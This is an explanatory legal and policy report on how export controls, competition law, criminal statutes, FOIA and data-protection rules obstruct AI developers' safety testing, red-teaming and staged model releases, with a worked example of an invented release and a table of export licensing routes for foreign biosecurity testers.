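# How Existing General Laws Obstruct AI Safety Measures, and How Exemptions and Reforms Are Won

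## Safety measures at release and the older laws they meet

Companies that build the most capable AI models try to reduce the harm a new model could do by testing it before release, restricting who may use it and for what, and sometimes holding it back. Legislators and agencies wrote much of the law that affects these steps before the technology existed. They wanted to keep weapons knowledge from hostile governments, stop rivals from fixing prices, punish people who trade in images of child abuse, or compensate the injured. These laws still apply to AI developers, and they sometimes obstruct safety measures. A safety measure here is any step a developer takes to reduce harm from a model, and a law obstructs that step if it forbids, delays, penalises or deters it.

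In October 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer asked the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to direct departments to grant exemptions, authorisations or clarifications for safety testing (Lehane, 2025). Most of the eleven-page letter concerns electricity, factories, training and government contracts. It also seeks relief from state AI safety laws for companies that cooperate with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests frontier models, meaning the most capable of their time. The letter is lobbying, and companies have an incentive to describe rules as roadblocks, but its requests on testing are specific enough to check because each links an area of law to a particular measure.

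### From first test to wide access

Testing begins before anyone outside the company sees the model. Staff measure what it can do and red-team it, deliberately trying to make it behave dangerously so that they can find and fix weaknesses. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a useful example because the company took nearly every measure with it. The model's system card, the document a developer publishes about its tests, describes a 24-hour internal review that Anthropic held before letting its own staff use the model widely. The company had never done this before, and wanted assurance that the model would not damage internal systems. Outside groups, including government organisations, tested the model for risks including cyberattack, loss of human control and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons.

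A developer that finds a danger has reason to tell the government, rivals whose models may share the fault, and the owners of whatever the model can break. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, counts information sharing and early-warning systems among a developer's protective measures in its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025). According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), its model Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers had not known about, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic reported flaws to the people who maintain the software. For many that had not yet been fixed, it published only a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint that lets it prove later what it knew without telling attackers where to look.

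If the test results justify a delay, a developer can postpone the release on its own while it builds protections, or it can agree with rivals that all of them will wait, so that none loses customers by being careful.

Restricted release, in which a developer gives a model only to selected users, is a middle course between withholding it and selling it to everyone. Anthropic chose this for Mythos Preview and announced it on 7 April 2026 under the name Project Glasswing. It gave the model to eleven named partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, for use in defensive security work. Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It reasoned that the same skill serves attack and defence, and it wanted defenders to gain time by getting the model first.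 The company committed up to $100 million in usage credits and promised to publish the lessons within 90 days.

Restricted release often grows into staged access, in which a developer admits more users in steps, each depending on the results of the last. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, traces the practice to 2019, when OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in stages so that people could assess each version before the next. On 2 June, Anthropic opened Mythos to about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, on condition that each met its security requirements. Its announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), said that no developer it knew of yet had safeguards strong enough for general release. A week later the company launched Fable 5, a model of the same class for the public, with safeguards that block hazardous cyber work.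 In August it also began offering access limited to finished products of the model, such as a suggested repair. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that customers with this access have far less room to misuse the model than those who can type instructions to it directly.

Developers may still limit and monitor how a model is used after its release. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, revised in October 2026, has three tiers of access, with identity checks for applicants and stricter requirements for the tiers that permit more offensive work. Anthropic reviews applications for the highest tier together with the US government. Every tier prohibits uses such as extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. Anthropic has to see what customers do to detect breaches, so by default it retains data for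 30 days for safety monitoring, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, its description of the current model in the series. The public counterpart, Fable 5.2, is the same underlying model with different safeguards. The restrictions therefore determine who may use which abilities, which makes it hard for a lawyer to say whether the company has released the model.

Some doubt that such restrictions are purely protective. RUSI reports that some observers took the Mythos announcement for a publicity stunt, and it raises its own objection about accountability, asking who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what an applicant can do after a refusal. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) raises a related concern about power, since the companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. That arrangement also invites claims under competition law. These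 doubts matter legally as well as politically, because a company that restricts a product by choice cannot answer a legal challenge by pointing to a duty and must defend the choice on its merits. Anthropic states in the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework under which it manages catastrophic risks, did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview.

### Statutes, regulations and the people who enforce them

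Several legal terms recur when a safety measure conflicts with existing law. A statute is a law that a legislature passes, and only the legislature can change its wording. Congress often leaves the details to an agency, which writes regulations. Regulations are binding like statutes, but the agency can amend them itself, normally by publishing a draft, taking comments, and then waiting 30 days before the new text takes effect. An agency that needs to act quickly can sometimes issue an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately, and take comments afterward.

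A licence is the government's permission for a particular party to do a particular thing that would otherwise be unlawful. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, decides whether to grant licences under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the American rules on goods and knowledge with both civilian and military uses.

Enforcement discretion is the freedom of officials to choose which violations they pursue. Prosecutors lack the staff to pursue all of them, and a broad statute can depend on their restraint for decades. The standard example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1984 federal statute against unauthorised computer access. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, notes that on a literal reading the statute made criminals of hundreds of millions of Americans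 who shared a password or looked at social media at work. Prosecutors left nearly all of them alone but did charge several people for breaking a website's terms or an employer's computer policy. Courts eventually narrowed the statute, and one remarked that "ubiquitous, seldom-prosecuted crimes invite arbitrary and discriminatory enforcement." Official restraint gives developers no lasting protection, because a new administration can abandon it without changing the law.

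It also does not bind anyone outside the government. Even if an agency approves an arrangement, a customer or competitor who says it harmed them can still bring a private lawsuit against the developer, usually seeking money or a court order to stop the arrangement.

Who can remove an obstruction depends largely on which of these instruments created it. BIS can rewrite its own regulation, for example, but neither BIS nor the White House can repeal a criminal statute.

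### Four ways a law obstructs

A law can obstruct a safety measure by forbidding an act the measure requires. To learn whether an image generator will produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM), a tester may have to make it produce some, but making or possessing such material is a crime. Lehane therefore asks the Justice Department to grant immunity to companies that test under strict containment and follow procedures that the department's specialist section or a reputable child-protection body has cleared.

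In other cases the act is lawful with permission, but getting permission takes longer than the release schedule allows. A developer that wants a foreign chemist to check a model's answers about nerve agents may need an export licence, even if the chemist works in California. Anthropic, for example, gave its staff the first early version of Mythos on 24 February and announced the restricted release six weeks later, on 7 April, when many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. On that schedule, an approval that took two months would come too late to inform the release decision.

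Some laws allow a safety measure but make it more burdensome for the developer. For example, a company that gives sensitive test results to CAISI may then have to fight a request for them under the Freedom of Information Act, which opens federal records to the public. Lehane asks for an exemption.

The remaining obstruction is legal uncertainty, which can lead lawyers to advise against acting. For example, two rival developers may consider postponing their models by a month, until both have fixed the same fault. If their lawyers say that a court would probably accept the plan but that nobody can promise it, the developers may drop the idea. Lawyers call this a chilling effect: people give up lawful conduct because they cannot be sure it is lawful. This obstruction is the hardest to document, because there is no record of a meeting that never took place. It is also the easiest to exaggerate,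 because a company that did not want to act can use legal advice as an excuse.

A single case can involve both slow permission and uncertainty about whether permission is needed. On weapons testing, Lehane asks the export authorities to provide general authorisations or to confirm that companies do not need them. OpenAI, despite having ample money for lawyers, was evidently not certain in late 2025 that the licence requirement applied to its testing at all, so the apparent delay in permission may partly be uncertainty. The difference matters because a letter of clarification can resolve uncertainty, whereas a real licence requirement calls for a licence or a new rule.

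### Why rules for other harms catch safety work

Harm is hard to define in advance and hard to prove afterwards, so legislators can rarely prohibit it directly. Instead, they prohibit something visible that usually goes with it. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* uses the term "governance misspecification" for cases where such a proxy fails to serve the rule's purpose. The term comes from AI research, where misspecification means that a system pursues the measurable proxy its engineers gave it and misses the goal they intended. The article illustrates the legal problem with an example from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, a rule that bans vehicles from a park. If the purpose is to prevent loud music, the ban is underinclusive, since most loudspeakers are not part of a vehicle. It is overinclusive if the purpose is to spare visitors diesel fumes, since it also keeps out vehicles that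 emit none. Laws that obstruct safety work are overinclusive in the same way.

The pattern fits the examples above fairly well. Export law treats passing weapons knowledge to a foreigner as a proxy for helping a foreign weapons programme, and the two usually go together. But when a specialist from an allied country checks whether a model gives dangerous answers, sharing that knowledge reduces the danger. Agreements between rivals to hold back a product are suspect under competition law because they ordinarily make customers pay more for less, and a joint pause to repair a safety fault looks the same from outside. Someone who possesses an abuse image is ordinarily a participant in the trade, but a red-teamer who has just shown that a model needs fixing by getting it to produce such an image possesses one too.

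A proxy becomes less accurate over time. In 1991 American export rules defined a supercomputer as any machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon passed that figure, and the government kept raising it, including three times in 2000, until it reached 85,000 million. By then buyers could link cheap machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, yet the measure stayed in use until 2006. The article bases this history on rules that governments wrote for particular technologies, and it does not compare them in depth with other kinds of law. Applying the same point to statutes on competition or child abuse, which nobody wrote with AI in mind, is reasonable but remains an analogy.

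The obvious fix is to replace the proxy with a rule that states its purpose, but such a rule is harder to obey and enforce. A speed limit of 55 is clearer than an instruction to drive safely, although some people drive safely at 60. The article cites the Sherman Act, the American competition statute of 1890, as a successful rule of the direct kind, since its first section simply outlaws agreements in restraint of trade. But that broad wording leaves two developers unsure whether they may agree on a pause. A legislature that replaces a crude prohibition with a flexible standard may therefore remove an outright ban but still deter people who are unsure what the law allows.

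Sometimes the older rule is working as intended. Stanford HAI's policy brief *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) distinguishes a mismatch between a rule and its target harm from "value conflict", an unacknowledged trade-off between two objectives. The ban on abuse images is partly a case of value conflict. It is deliberately strict because a guilty person can try to use any exception as a defence. An exemption for testers might well be right, but it would give up some of that strictness, and its advocates ought to say how much.

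### Obstruction by accident and by decision

The effects described so far were unintended. For example, Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) warn in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that regulations against the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the risk from such weapons. A government may also use the same legal power to stop a particular release deliberately. In June 2026, the Commerce Secretary used export controls to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models.

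When a rule blocks a safety test by accident, the developer mostly has to explain the problem, and an official who learns of it may be glad to clarify or amend the rule. An official who has chosen to stop a release already knows what the order does, so the developer has to dispute the judgement behind it, dispute the authority for it, or satisfy the concern. The official may also be right. Halting the spread of a dangerous model is itself a safety measure, and a company that calls the order an obstruction assumes the official is wrong. Any reform that narrows a power to allow safety testing also has to settle how much power to stop a release officials should keep.

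## How a legal review finds an obstruction

Before a developer can dispute a rule or ask an official to change it, its lawyers must establish which part of the plan conflicts with which law. They cannot give a single answer to "may we release this model to selected users?", because a release consists of many acts and most of them are plainly lawful. A review can proceed in six steps:

1. Split the measure into acts, and record for each one who gives what to whom, where, and under what agreement.
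2. Screen each act against each body of law.
3. Name the kind of obstruction: a prohibition, a slow permission, an added burden or uncertainty.
4. Check whether the text of the law forbids the act or whether counsel is only being cautious.
5. Compare the time a permission takes with the release date.
6. Decide whether to redesign the act, seek permission, accept the risk or press for reform.

No agency prescribes this sequence. It is ordinary compliance work, arranged for a product with a deadline.

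### An invented release, act by act

This example uses an invented company and plan. The company has a model that is good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and it wants to give selected users access 12 weeks after its board approves the project. Ten testers, four of them foreign nationals, will red-team the model for three weeks at the company's office in California. Engineers will then need two weeks to fix what the testers find. Forty American companies, some with staff in the European Union, will use the model to defend their own systems. One government agency will examine the model before these companies use it. The company will also consult two rivals whose models may share a fault.

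A reviewer should find more than the four transactions that appear on paper. The testers receive access to the model and documents on attack techniques. They then direct the model at computer systems that somebody owns. The partners' employees send proof of identity, and the company keeps a record of what they type. The agency receives test results, which may become government records. The rivals receive a description of the fault and perhaps the planned release date, although they do not need the date to fix anything.

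Separating the acts narrows the problem because a law often applies to only one of them. The export question, for example, concerns only what the four foreign testers see, not the other six testers.

The reviewer also needs to know whom each recipient reports to. Suppose the agency is CAISI, the government's testing centre. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its staff have begun reporting informally to a White House office. A company that agreed to share results with the centre's technical staff should therefore ask who else will read them.

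A written checklist helps lawyers screen for obstructions beyond the law that everyone is already discussing. The American law firm Holland & Knight provides a useful one in an autumn 2026 article on agreements to slow AI development. The firm treats antitrust (competition) law as the central difficulty, but it also lists intellectual property, trade secrets, the allocation of liability, export controls, foreign AI regulation, directors' duties, state laws on frontier AI and private lawsuits. For a model that can attack computers, the reviewer would add the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, data protection and the rules on government records.

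### Prohibition or caution

Some of the conflicts in the example are real but easy to avoid. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a tester who breaks into a system without its owner's authorisation may commit a crime, even with a good motive. The company can instead run the tests on its own copies of the software or get written consent. Either solution takes a few days.

Counsel narrows the export conflict by reading the text closely. The EAR treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export (a "deemed export"), but they exempt lawful permanent residents and do not cover published information. Suppose that one of the four foreign testers is a permanent resident, that some of the attack documents contain unpublished controlled technology, and that no licence exception covers the other three testers. The company then needs a licence only to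 share those documents with those three. A memo advising it to keep foreigners off the project would greatly overstate the obstacle.

Legal advice about dealing with rivals depends on what the companies will agree to do. Holland & Knight contrasts a joint promise to slow development with a joint investment in safety research in which each company sets its own timetable. A court would view these very differently, even if the same concern for safety motivated both. The invented company wants only to warn its rivals about a fault, so its lawyers can write a protocol that limits the conversation to technical facts and excludes release dates, prices and customers. Some uncertainty remains, but a flat instruction never to speak to a rival would be a precaution rather than a legal requirement.

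A reviewer can test whether counsel is being too cautious by asking which words of the rule the safety measure would breach, who could enforce them, and whether anyone has enforced them against similar conduct. If counsel cannot answer, the concern may still be justified, but the review should record it as "uncertainty" rather than "prohibition".

### The permission that sets the release date

The company now needs a realistic estimate of how long a licence takes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Procedures for processing license applications* sets a legal limit of 90 calendar days for BIS to resolve an application or refer it to the President. BIS has nine days for its initial review, and any other agencies it consults have 30 days to make a recommendation. Disagreements go to higher committees, and the count of days pauses while an applicant answers a request for more information.

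Actual review times are harder to establish. The *Annual Report to Congress* of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives an average of 62 days for the roughly 30,500 applications the bureau processed in 2025, when a 43-day government shutdown slowed reviews. In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in July, senators compared this average with 38 days in 2023 and cited reports that BIS was holding some applications indefinitely. Exporters surveyed for *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, described far longer waits. Of those who reported review times, 56 per cent gave an average of more than 180 days, and only 22 per cent said their reviews finished within the legal limit.

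The survey is weak evidence about a typical licence. It drew 31 substantive responses, about two-thirds of them from the semiconductor industry, through trade associations with an interest in the result. Many of the firms sell mainly to China, where delays seem to be worst. But the median was 135 days even among the seven firms that did not name China as a primary market, and some respondents complained of particularly long delays for deemed exports. The official average is too broad, because it combines every kind of application, with no separate figure for deemed exports. For planning, 62 days is better treated as a favourable case than as a forecast.

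The government's own examination also takes time. In June 2026 the President signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that told officials to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber capabilities. Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some in industry wanted 14. Ninety days of access alone would have lasted longer than the invented company's 12-week plan.

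The table summarizes the acts. Figures marked with an asterisk are assumptions for the example, and the others follow from the legal limits and averages above.

| Act | Law or procedure | Kind of obstruction | Weeks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three foreign testers read controlled attack documents | EAR | Slow permission | 2* to prepare the application, then 9 at the 2025 average or 13 at the legal limit |
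| Testers direct the model at computer systems | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Prohibition, unless the owner consents | 1* |
| The agency examines the model and keeps the results | Voluntary federal framework; Freedom of Information Act | Added burden | Up to 4 and a few days |
| The company warns two rivals of a shared fault | Antitrust law | Uncertainty | 1* |
| The company checks identities and stores usage logs | Data-protection law | Added burden | 3* |
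| Partners' staff in Europe use the model | EAR | Uncertainty about whether access is an export | 2* |

Most of this work can proceed at the same time, so the release date depends on the longest chain of tasks that must follow one another, not on the sum of the last column. Testing and repairs take five weeks, so the licence must arrive by the end of week 7 for all ten testers to take part on schedule. The company needs two weeks to prepare its application, and BIS, at its average speed, takes about nine more, so the licence arrives at the end of week 11. The partners then get the model at the end of week 16, four weeks late. A review that used the full 90 days would move the release to week 20, and one of 180 days to week 33.

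The agency can examine the model while testing and repairs continue, and the remaining work takes three weeks at most. The release date therefore depends on how long the export licence takes, and hiring more privacy lawyers would not bring it forward.

The company could redesign the test so that the three foreign specialists write attack scenarios from published sources, while their seven colleagues run them and read the controlled material. Even if the agency insisted on waiting for the repaired model, testing, repairs and the 30-day examination would then take less than ten weeks, and the release could go ahead in week 12. But a specialist who cannot see a surprising answer cannot ask the follow-up question that might expose the real danger. So the company should still apply for the licence, and admit no users beyond the first 40 until the three specialists have finished a full test.

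A company can reasonably accept the risk of the conversation with rivals if the protocol is good, but it would be unwise to proceed without a licence that counsel has concluded it needs. BIS reports about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties for 2025, up from about $16 million the year before, so a company should not count on leniency.

Reform would come too late for this release, and even an exemption that the law already provides may take too long. *ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform*, the International Center for Law & Economics' reply to a White House inquiry, gives an example from the car industry. In January 2018, General Motors petitioned for exemptions from vehicle safety standards for a self-driving car. The regulator took 15 months to ask for public comment, and the company withdrew the petition in 2020 without a final decision.

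### Identity checks and stored logs

Restricted release requires a company to know who its users are and what they do, so the company collects personal data about them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can apply to a Californian company that offers its service to people in the EU. If it does, the company needs one of six lawful bases for each use of personal data: the person's consent, a contract with that person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or the legitimate interests of the company or a third party.

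Consent is a weak legal basis for safety monitoring, because an employee whose job requires the model can hardly refuse. Legal obligation is unavailable if no law required the safety measure. The most likely basis is therefore legitimate interests. The company must show that its aim is legitimate, that it needs the data to achieve that aim, and that the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh that aim. The preamble to the GDPR recognises network and information security as a legitimate interest, which helps with the first requirement but does not settle the other two.

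Even when the developer has a lawful basis for collecting personal data, the principle of minimisation requires the data to be adequate, relevant and no more than the purpose requires. To admit an engineer, the developer may need proof that a named person works for an approved partner. It probably does not need to keep a scan of that person's passport after the check, and it may never need the passport if the partner can vouch for its staff. Facial recognition must meet a stricter standard, because the GDPR gives biometric identification special protection.

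Usage logs are harder to minimise. A month of prompts may contain customers' names, private emails and pieces of confidential code, but a developer may need that history to catch an attacker who spreads a harmful project over many innocent-looking requests. Anthropic's default retention period of 30 days is easier to defend if the company can show how long its monitors take to detect such patterns. A developer can delete ordinary logs on schedule, keep flagged ones longer, store names separately from prompts and restrict which employees may read the logs. It needs a separate justification to train a model on the same logs later. These rules seldom forbid a staged release, but they require decisions before the first user logs on, and a written impact assessment where the risk to people is high.

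### The White House request and OpenAI's reply

A government can review its own laws in much the same way. On 26 September 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published a request in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, for the public to identify federal statutes, regulations, guidance, forms and procedures that "unnecessarily hinder" the development, deployment or adoption of AI. The administration had ordered the inquiry in its AI Action Plan that July. Comments were due by 27 October, and the official docket records 793.

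OSTP started from the idea that most federal rules assume a human operator. A rule may require a person to supervise a process or explain a decision, for instance, or it may provide for testing a product that never changes after approval. OSTP sorted the resulting barriers partly by what it would take to remove them:

- **Regulatory mismatch:** a requirement does not suit AI, but an agency could still achieve its purpose by applying the rule flexibly, for example through a waiver, an exemption or a pilot programme.
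- **Structural incompatibility:** the law cannot accommodate the activity at all, perhaps because a statute demands a human decision-maker, and only new legislation or a thorough rewriting of the regulations would help.
- **Lack of clarity:** a law plausibly covers the activity but nobody knows how, so agencies could issue guidance, standards or a statement of enforcement priorities.
- **Direct hindrance:** a rule targets AI itself, such as guidance that keeps federal employees from using it on their work computers.
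- **Organisational factors:** an agency already has the flexibility it needs but fails to use it, for instance because its staff do not know about it.

OSTP designed this scheme to speed up adoption, and safety work fits its categories only loosely. Export controls on weapons knowledge can obstruct a test, but not because they assume a human operator. They fall under "lack of clarity" if a developer cannot tell whether it needs a licence. If it does need one and BIS could waive the requirement, they are closer to "mismatch". A criminal statute with no exception for testers comes closest to "structural incompatibility".

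OpenAI replied on the last day. Lehane made the requests for export authorisations and for immunity in child-safety testing under the heading "Remove regulatory roadblocks to safety testing". The export request covered both BIS and the Directorate of Defense Trade Controls, the State Department office that controls military items. Lehane also said that agencies interpret requirements to keep federal data within the United States inconsistently, and that this impedes the use of commercial AI infrastructure for testing and evaluation. He proposed temporary exceptions for approved pilot projects.

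The reply gives little detail about the obstructions. OSTP had asked respondents to describe the constrained activity and cite the relevant sections of the regulations or statutes. In the requests on safety testing, Lehane identifies the agencies and the kind of work but cites no section. The letter describes a "lengthy license approval process" without naming a test that OpenAI delayed or giving the number of weeks it lost. An official who wanted to help would first have had to work out which acts need permission and how long it takes to get.

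Other respondents disagreed about the inquiry's premise. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research organisation, urged agencies to make more use of waivers and pilots and to audit rules that assume a human operator. The advocacy group EPIC objected, in *Comments from the Electronic Privacy Information Center*, to treating existing laws as hindrances when they protect the people AI affects. This is a fair criticism of the inquiry's design. OSTP asked only what each rule obstructs, so it was likely to collect a long list of drawbacks and hear about the benefits mainly from people who rejected the question.

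### What the government did with the replies

There is little public evidence that OSTP acted on the requests about safety testing. Its director, Kratsios (2026), in *Advancing America's AI Action Plan*, told a House subcommittee in January that the office was working with industry and the public to relieve innovators of undue burdens, but he identified no rule that would change.

Seven months later, the Wilson Center's audit, *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), credited the request with starting the promised regulatory review. The actions it lists next concern state law. A December 2025 executive order set up a process to identify state AI policies the administration might challenge, and in January the Justice Department formed a task force to challenge such laws in court. In March the administration asked Congress for a national AI standard that would override some state laws,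 and for more regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test products under supervision with relaxed rules. As of 27 August, the audit named no federal rule that an agency had changed in response to the comments.

That does not prove that nothing happened. An agency can clarify a rule in a private letter, and the Wilson Center could not publicly verify progress on 33 of the plan's 103 recommendations. But private advice to one company does not help other companies that have never seen it.

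The June 2026 executive order on frontier models made one part of safety work easier, because it provides for a channel through which developers can offer the government early access. But it contains no exemption from export, antitrust or criminal law, and it requires officials to act consistently with existing law. A developer that uses the channel therefore still needs any licence it needed before.

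Another report, on the risks and opportunities of AI, is due early in 2027. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the interagency "Super Intelligence Force" responsible for it, which was announced on 4 October 2026 and has 120 days to report. The force's announced task is to coordinate federal policy, so it could take up the obstructions to testing but does not have to.

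### How reviews go wrong

Lawyers have a reason to be too cautious. If a test breaks the law, people will ask who approved it, but nobody will trace an undiscovered flaw to the memo that prevented the test. In the invented release, a lawyer might remove all four specialists who are foreign nationals from the project, even though the problem concerned only three of them and one set of documents.

A "citizens only" policy might also break another law. American immigration law prohibits most employers from rejecting job applicants because of their citizenship status, and it protects many permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum. The export rules generally treat these people like citizens. If the company hires its testers as employees, the policy could therefore expose it to a discrimination claim without reducing its export risk. A specialist in export law could easily miss this,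 so the reviewer should screen each proposed redesign as if it were a new act.

Other pairs of laws also conflict. Privacy counsel may want to delete usage logs that the security team needs to trace an attack, and that a court may later order the company to preserve. An export lawyer may cut the technical details of a flaw from a warning to customers, leaving it too vague to protect them or to protect the company from a lawsuit. Neither specialist has made a mistake within their own field, so someone responsible for the whole release has to settle the conflict.

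Companies also present commercial wishes as safety needs. Lehane's letter proposes removing barriers to "safety testing and government adoption", although government adoption mainly means selling to the government more quickly. A reader can tell safety needs from commercial wishes by checking whether a request covers more than the act that reduces the danger. The conditions on the proposed immunity for child-safety testing keep it fairly narrow. The export request covers safety work by vetted personnel but also "other sensitive domains", which an official would want defined. The proposal to shield companies that cooperate with CAISI from state laws on frontier safety goes much further. A company can already give the centre a model to test without that protection, so the protection would reward testing while removing whatever safety the state laws provide.

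A commercial motive does not disqualify a request. The companies that wanted the government's early access cut to 14 days stood to gain from faster sales, but a shorter wait would also have given hospitals and banks a defensive tool sooner. Officials had to judge whether they could find a serious danger in that time, which did not depend on why the companies asked.

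## Testing weapons-related knowledge with foreign experts under export law

In the invented release, the wait for an export licence delayed everything else. Real developers face the same rules when they test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because many of the specialists who can judge its answers are not American. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that export law can therefore keep developers from finding out what an attacker could learn from their models. How much the law obstructs a test depends on what knowledge the test produces, who reads it and which agency controls it.

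### How a test result becomes an export

A biosecurity test measures how much a model could help someone at each stage of making a weapon. Evaluators may ask short factual questions or hold long conversations about weapon ideas. They may also tell the model to design a pathogen's genetic sequence and write matching laboratory instructions, or to engineer a harmless organism in place of a dangerous one. Developers do some of this testing themselves and hire outside evaluators for the rest. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, few people do this work, and many of them are foreign nationals.

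Suppose an American tester in San Francisco gets an unreleased model to explain how to produce ricin, a poison found in castor beans, and a British colleague reads the answer to judge whether the method would work. The EAR apply to the answer if it is "technology", meaning information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. This definition depends on content, so it makes no difference whether an engineer or a model wrote the text, according to *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, an article in the online law and security journal Just Security.

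The exemption for published information has limits. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, technology counts as published once it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. A textbook passage therefore stays exempt even if a company keeps a copy in a confidential file. But a model can combine scattered facts into a working method that nobody has published and that the company will not publish either. Just Security adds that a model's answer to one person's prompt is not publication, even if anyone may use the model.

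The EAR also exempt fundamental research, whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. The exemption ends when a researcher or company decides to restrict the results. A responsible developer would never publish a new method for making ricin, and withholding it brings the method under the EAR.

The export happens when the British colleague reads the answer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release* covers visual inspection as well as spoken and written exchanges, so describing the method aloud would also be an export. Under the Bureau's *§ 734.13 Export*, a release to a foreign person in the United States is an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. According to the Bureau's *Deemed Export FAQs*, the company needs a licence only if it would need one to send the same technology to that country. It would need one to send a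 method of producing ricin.

Much of what a test produces does not count as technology under export law. A report that the model answered 43 of 50 questions correctly contains no instructions for making a poison, so a developer can normally share scores with foreign managers and restrict only the transcripts. However, a specialist who has to judge a method needs to read the transcript.

Sorting transcripts is slow because, according to Just Security, an expert typically needs hours to decide whether a piece of information is subject to control. At two hours per answer, one specialist would need 25 working weeks to classify 500 answers. A developer therefore has to classify whole topics before the test and treat every answer on a sensitive topic as controlled, even if it turns out to be harmless.

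### Two sets of export rules

A single test can also fall under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the stricter American rules on military items and the "technical data" needed to make or use them. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls administers the ITAR.

The EAR cover listed pathogens and toxins. The ITAR cover biological agents specifically developed or modified to cause more casualties, degrade equipment or damage crops, according to *Controlled Items*, a guide for researchers at OHSU, an Oregon medical university. An answer about growing a natural bacterium would therefore usually fall under the EAR, but one about making it deadlier could fall under the ITAR.

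The exclusions for public information differ too. Posting a document on an open website makes it "published" under the EAR. The ITAR's narrower "public domain" exclusion depends on listed channels such as bookshops, public libraries and university research. Just Security warns that information may qualify for the EAR exclusion but not the ITAR one.

The EAR and the ITAR also determine a tester's nationality differently. The EAR uses the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. The corresponding ITAR rule, *22 C.F.R. § 120.50*, treats a release as an export to every country where the person holds or has ever held citizenship, or now holds permanent residency. Showing technical data to a naturalised Canadian who gave up Chinese citizenship decades ago is therefore also an export to China under the ITAR, although the EAR treats that person as Canadian.

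The EAR have become much less of an obstacle for testers from allied countries. Until December 2023, BIS required a licence to export technology related to the listed pathogens and toxins to any destination. A rule in the Federal Register (2023) then removed most of those requirements for the 43 members of the Australia Group, which coordinate their export controls on chemical and biological items. BIS estimated that the change would eliminate about 1,000 licence applications a year, according to *BIS issues three new rules to ease certain export licensing requirements* by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

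The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 742* still requires a licence to export technology for producing or disposing of ricin or saxitoxin to any country, including Britain and Canada. The numbering in the Bureau's *Implementation of Certain Australia Group Decisions* (2024) confirms that the rule covers these two toxins. Saxitoxin is a nerve poison found in some shellfish. Bloomfield and colleagues give Nipah virus and the 1918 influenza strain as examples of what the EAR control, but a British tester can now read an answer about producing either virus without an EAR licence.

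The ITAR offer no such relief. Their exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia exclude controlled information about biological agents. This gap is serious because a developer most needs an expert's opinion when a model suggests how to make an agent more harmful.

It is unclear how often a biosecurity test produces ITAR data. The Law Reform Institute, which Schnabel heads and where Khawam works, tested publicly available models from four leading American developers with the help of a specialist who had classified items for the State Department. Just Security reports that every model produced information that would probably qualify as ITAR technical data in at least one category of military equipment. The testers asked straightforward questions and did not try to defeat the models' safeguards. But nobody built anything to check the answers, and the institute did not disclose the categories,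 so the result may not concern biology. The result is good evidence that models can produce ITAR data, but not that a typical biosecurity test will.

### Routes for four nationalities

The table covers unpublished technology for producing biological agents. It applies to testers who work in the United States, have only ever held one citizenship, are not American permanent residents and do not work for an organisation under American trade restrictions.

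| Tester | EAR: most listed pathogens and toxins | EAR: ricin and saxitoxin | ITAR: agents modified for military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| British | No licence | Licence, unless an exception applies | State Department authorisation |
| Canadian | No licence | Licence, unless an exception applies | State Department authorisation |
| Indian | No licence, as a national of an Australia Group member | Licence, unless an exception applies | State Department authorisation |
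| Chinese | Licence | Licence | Authorisation required, with a policy of denial |

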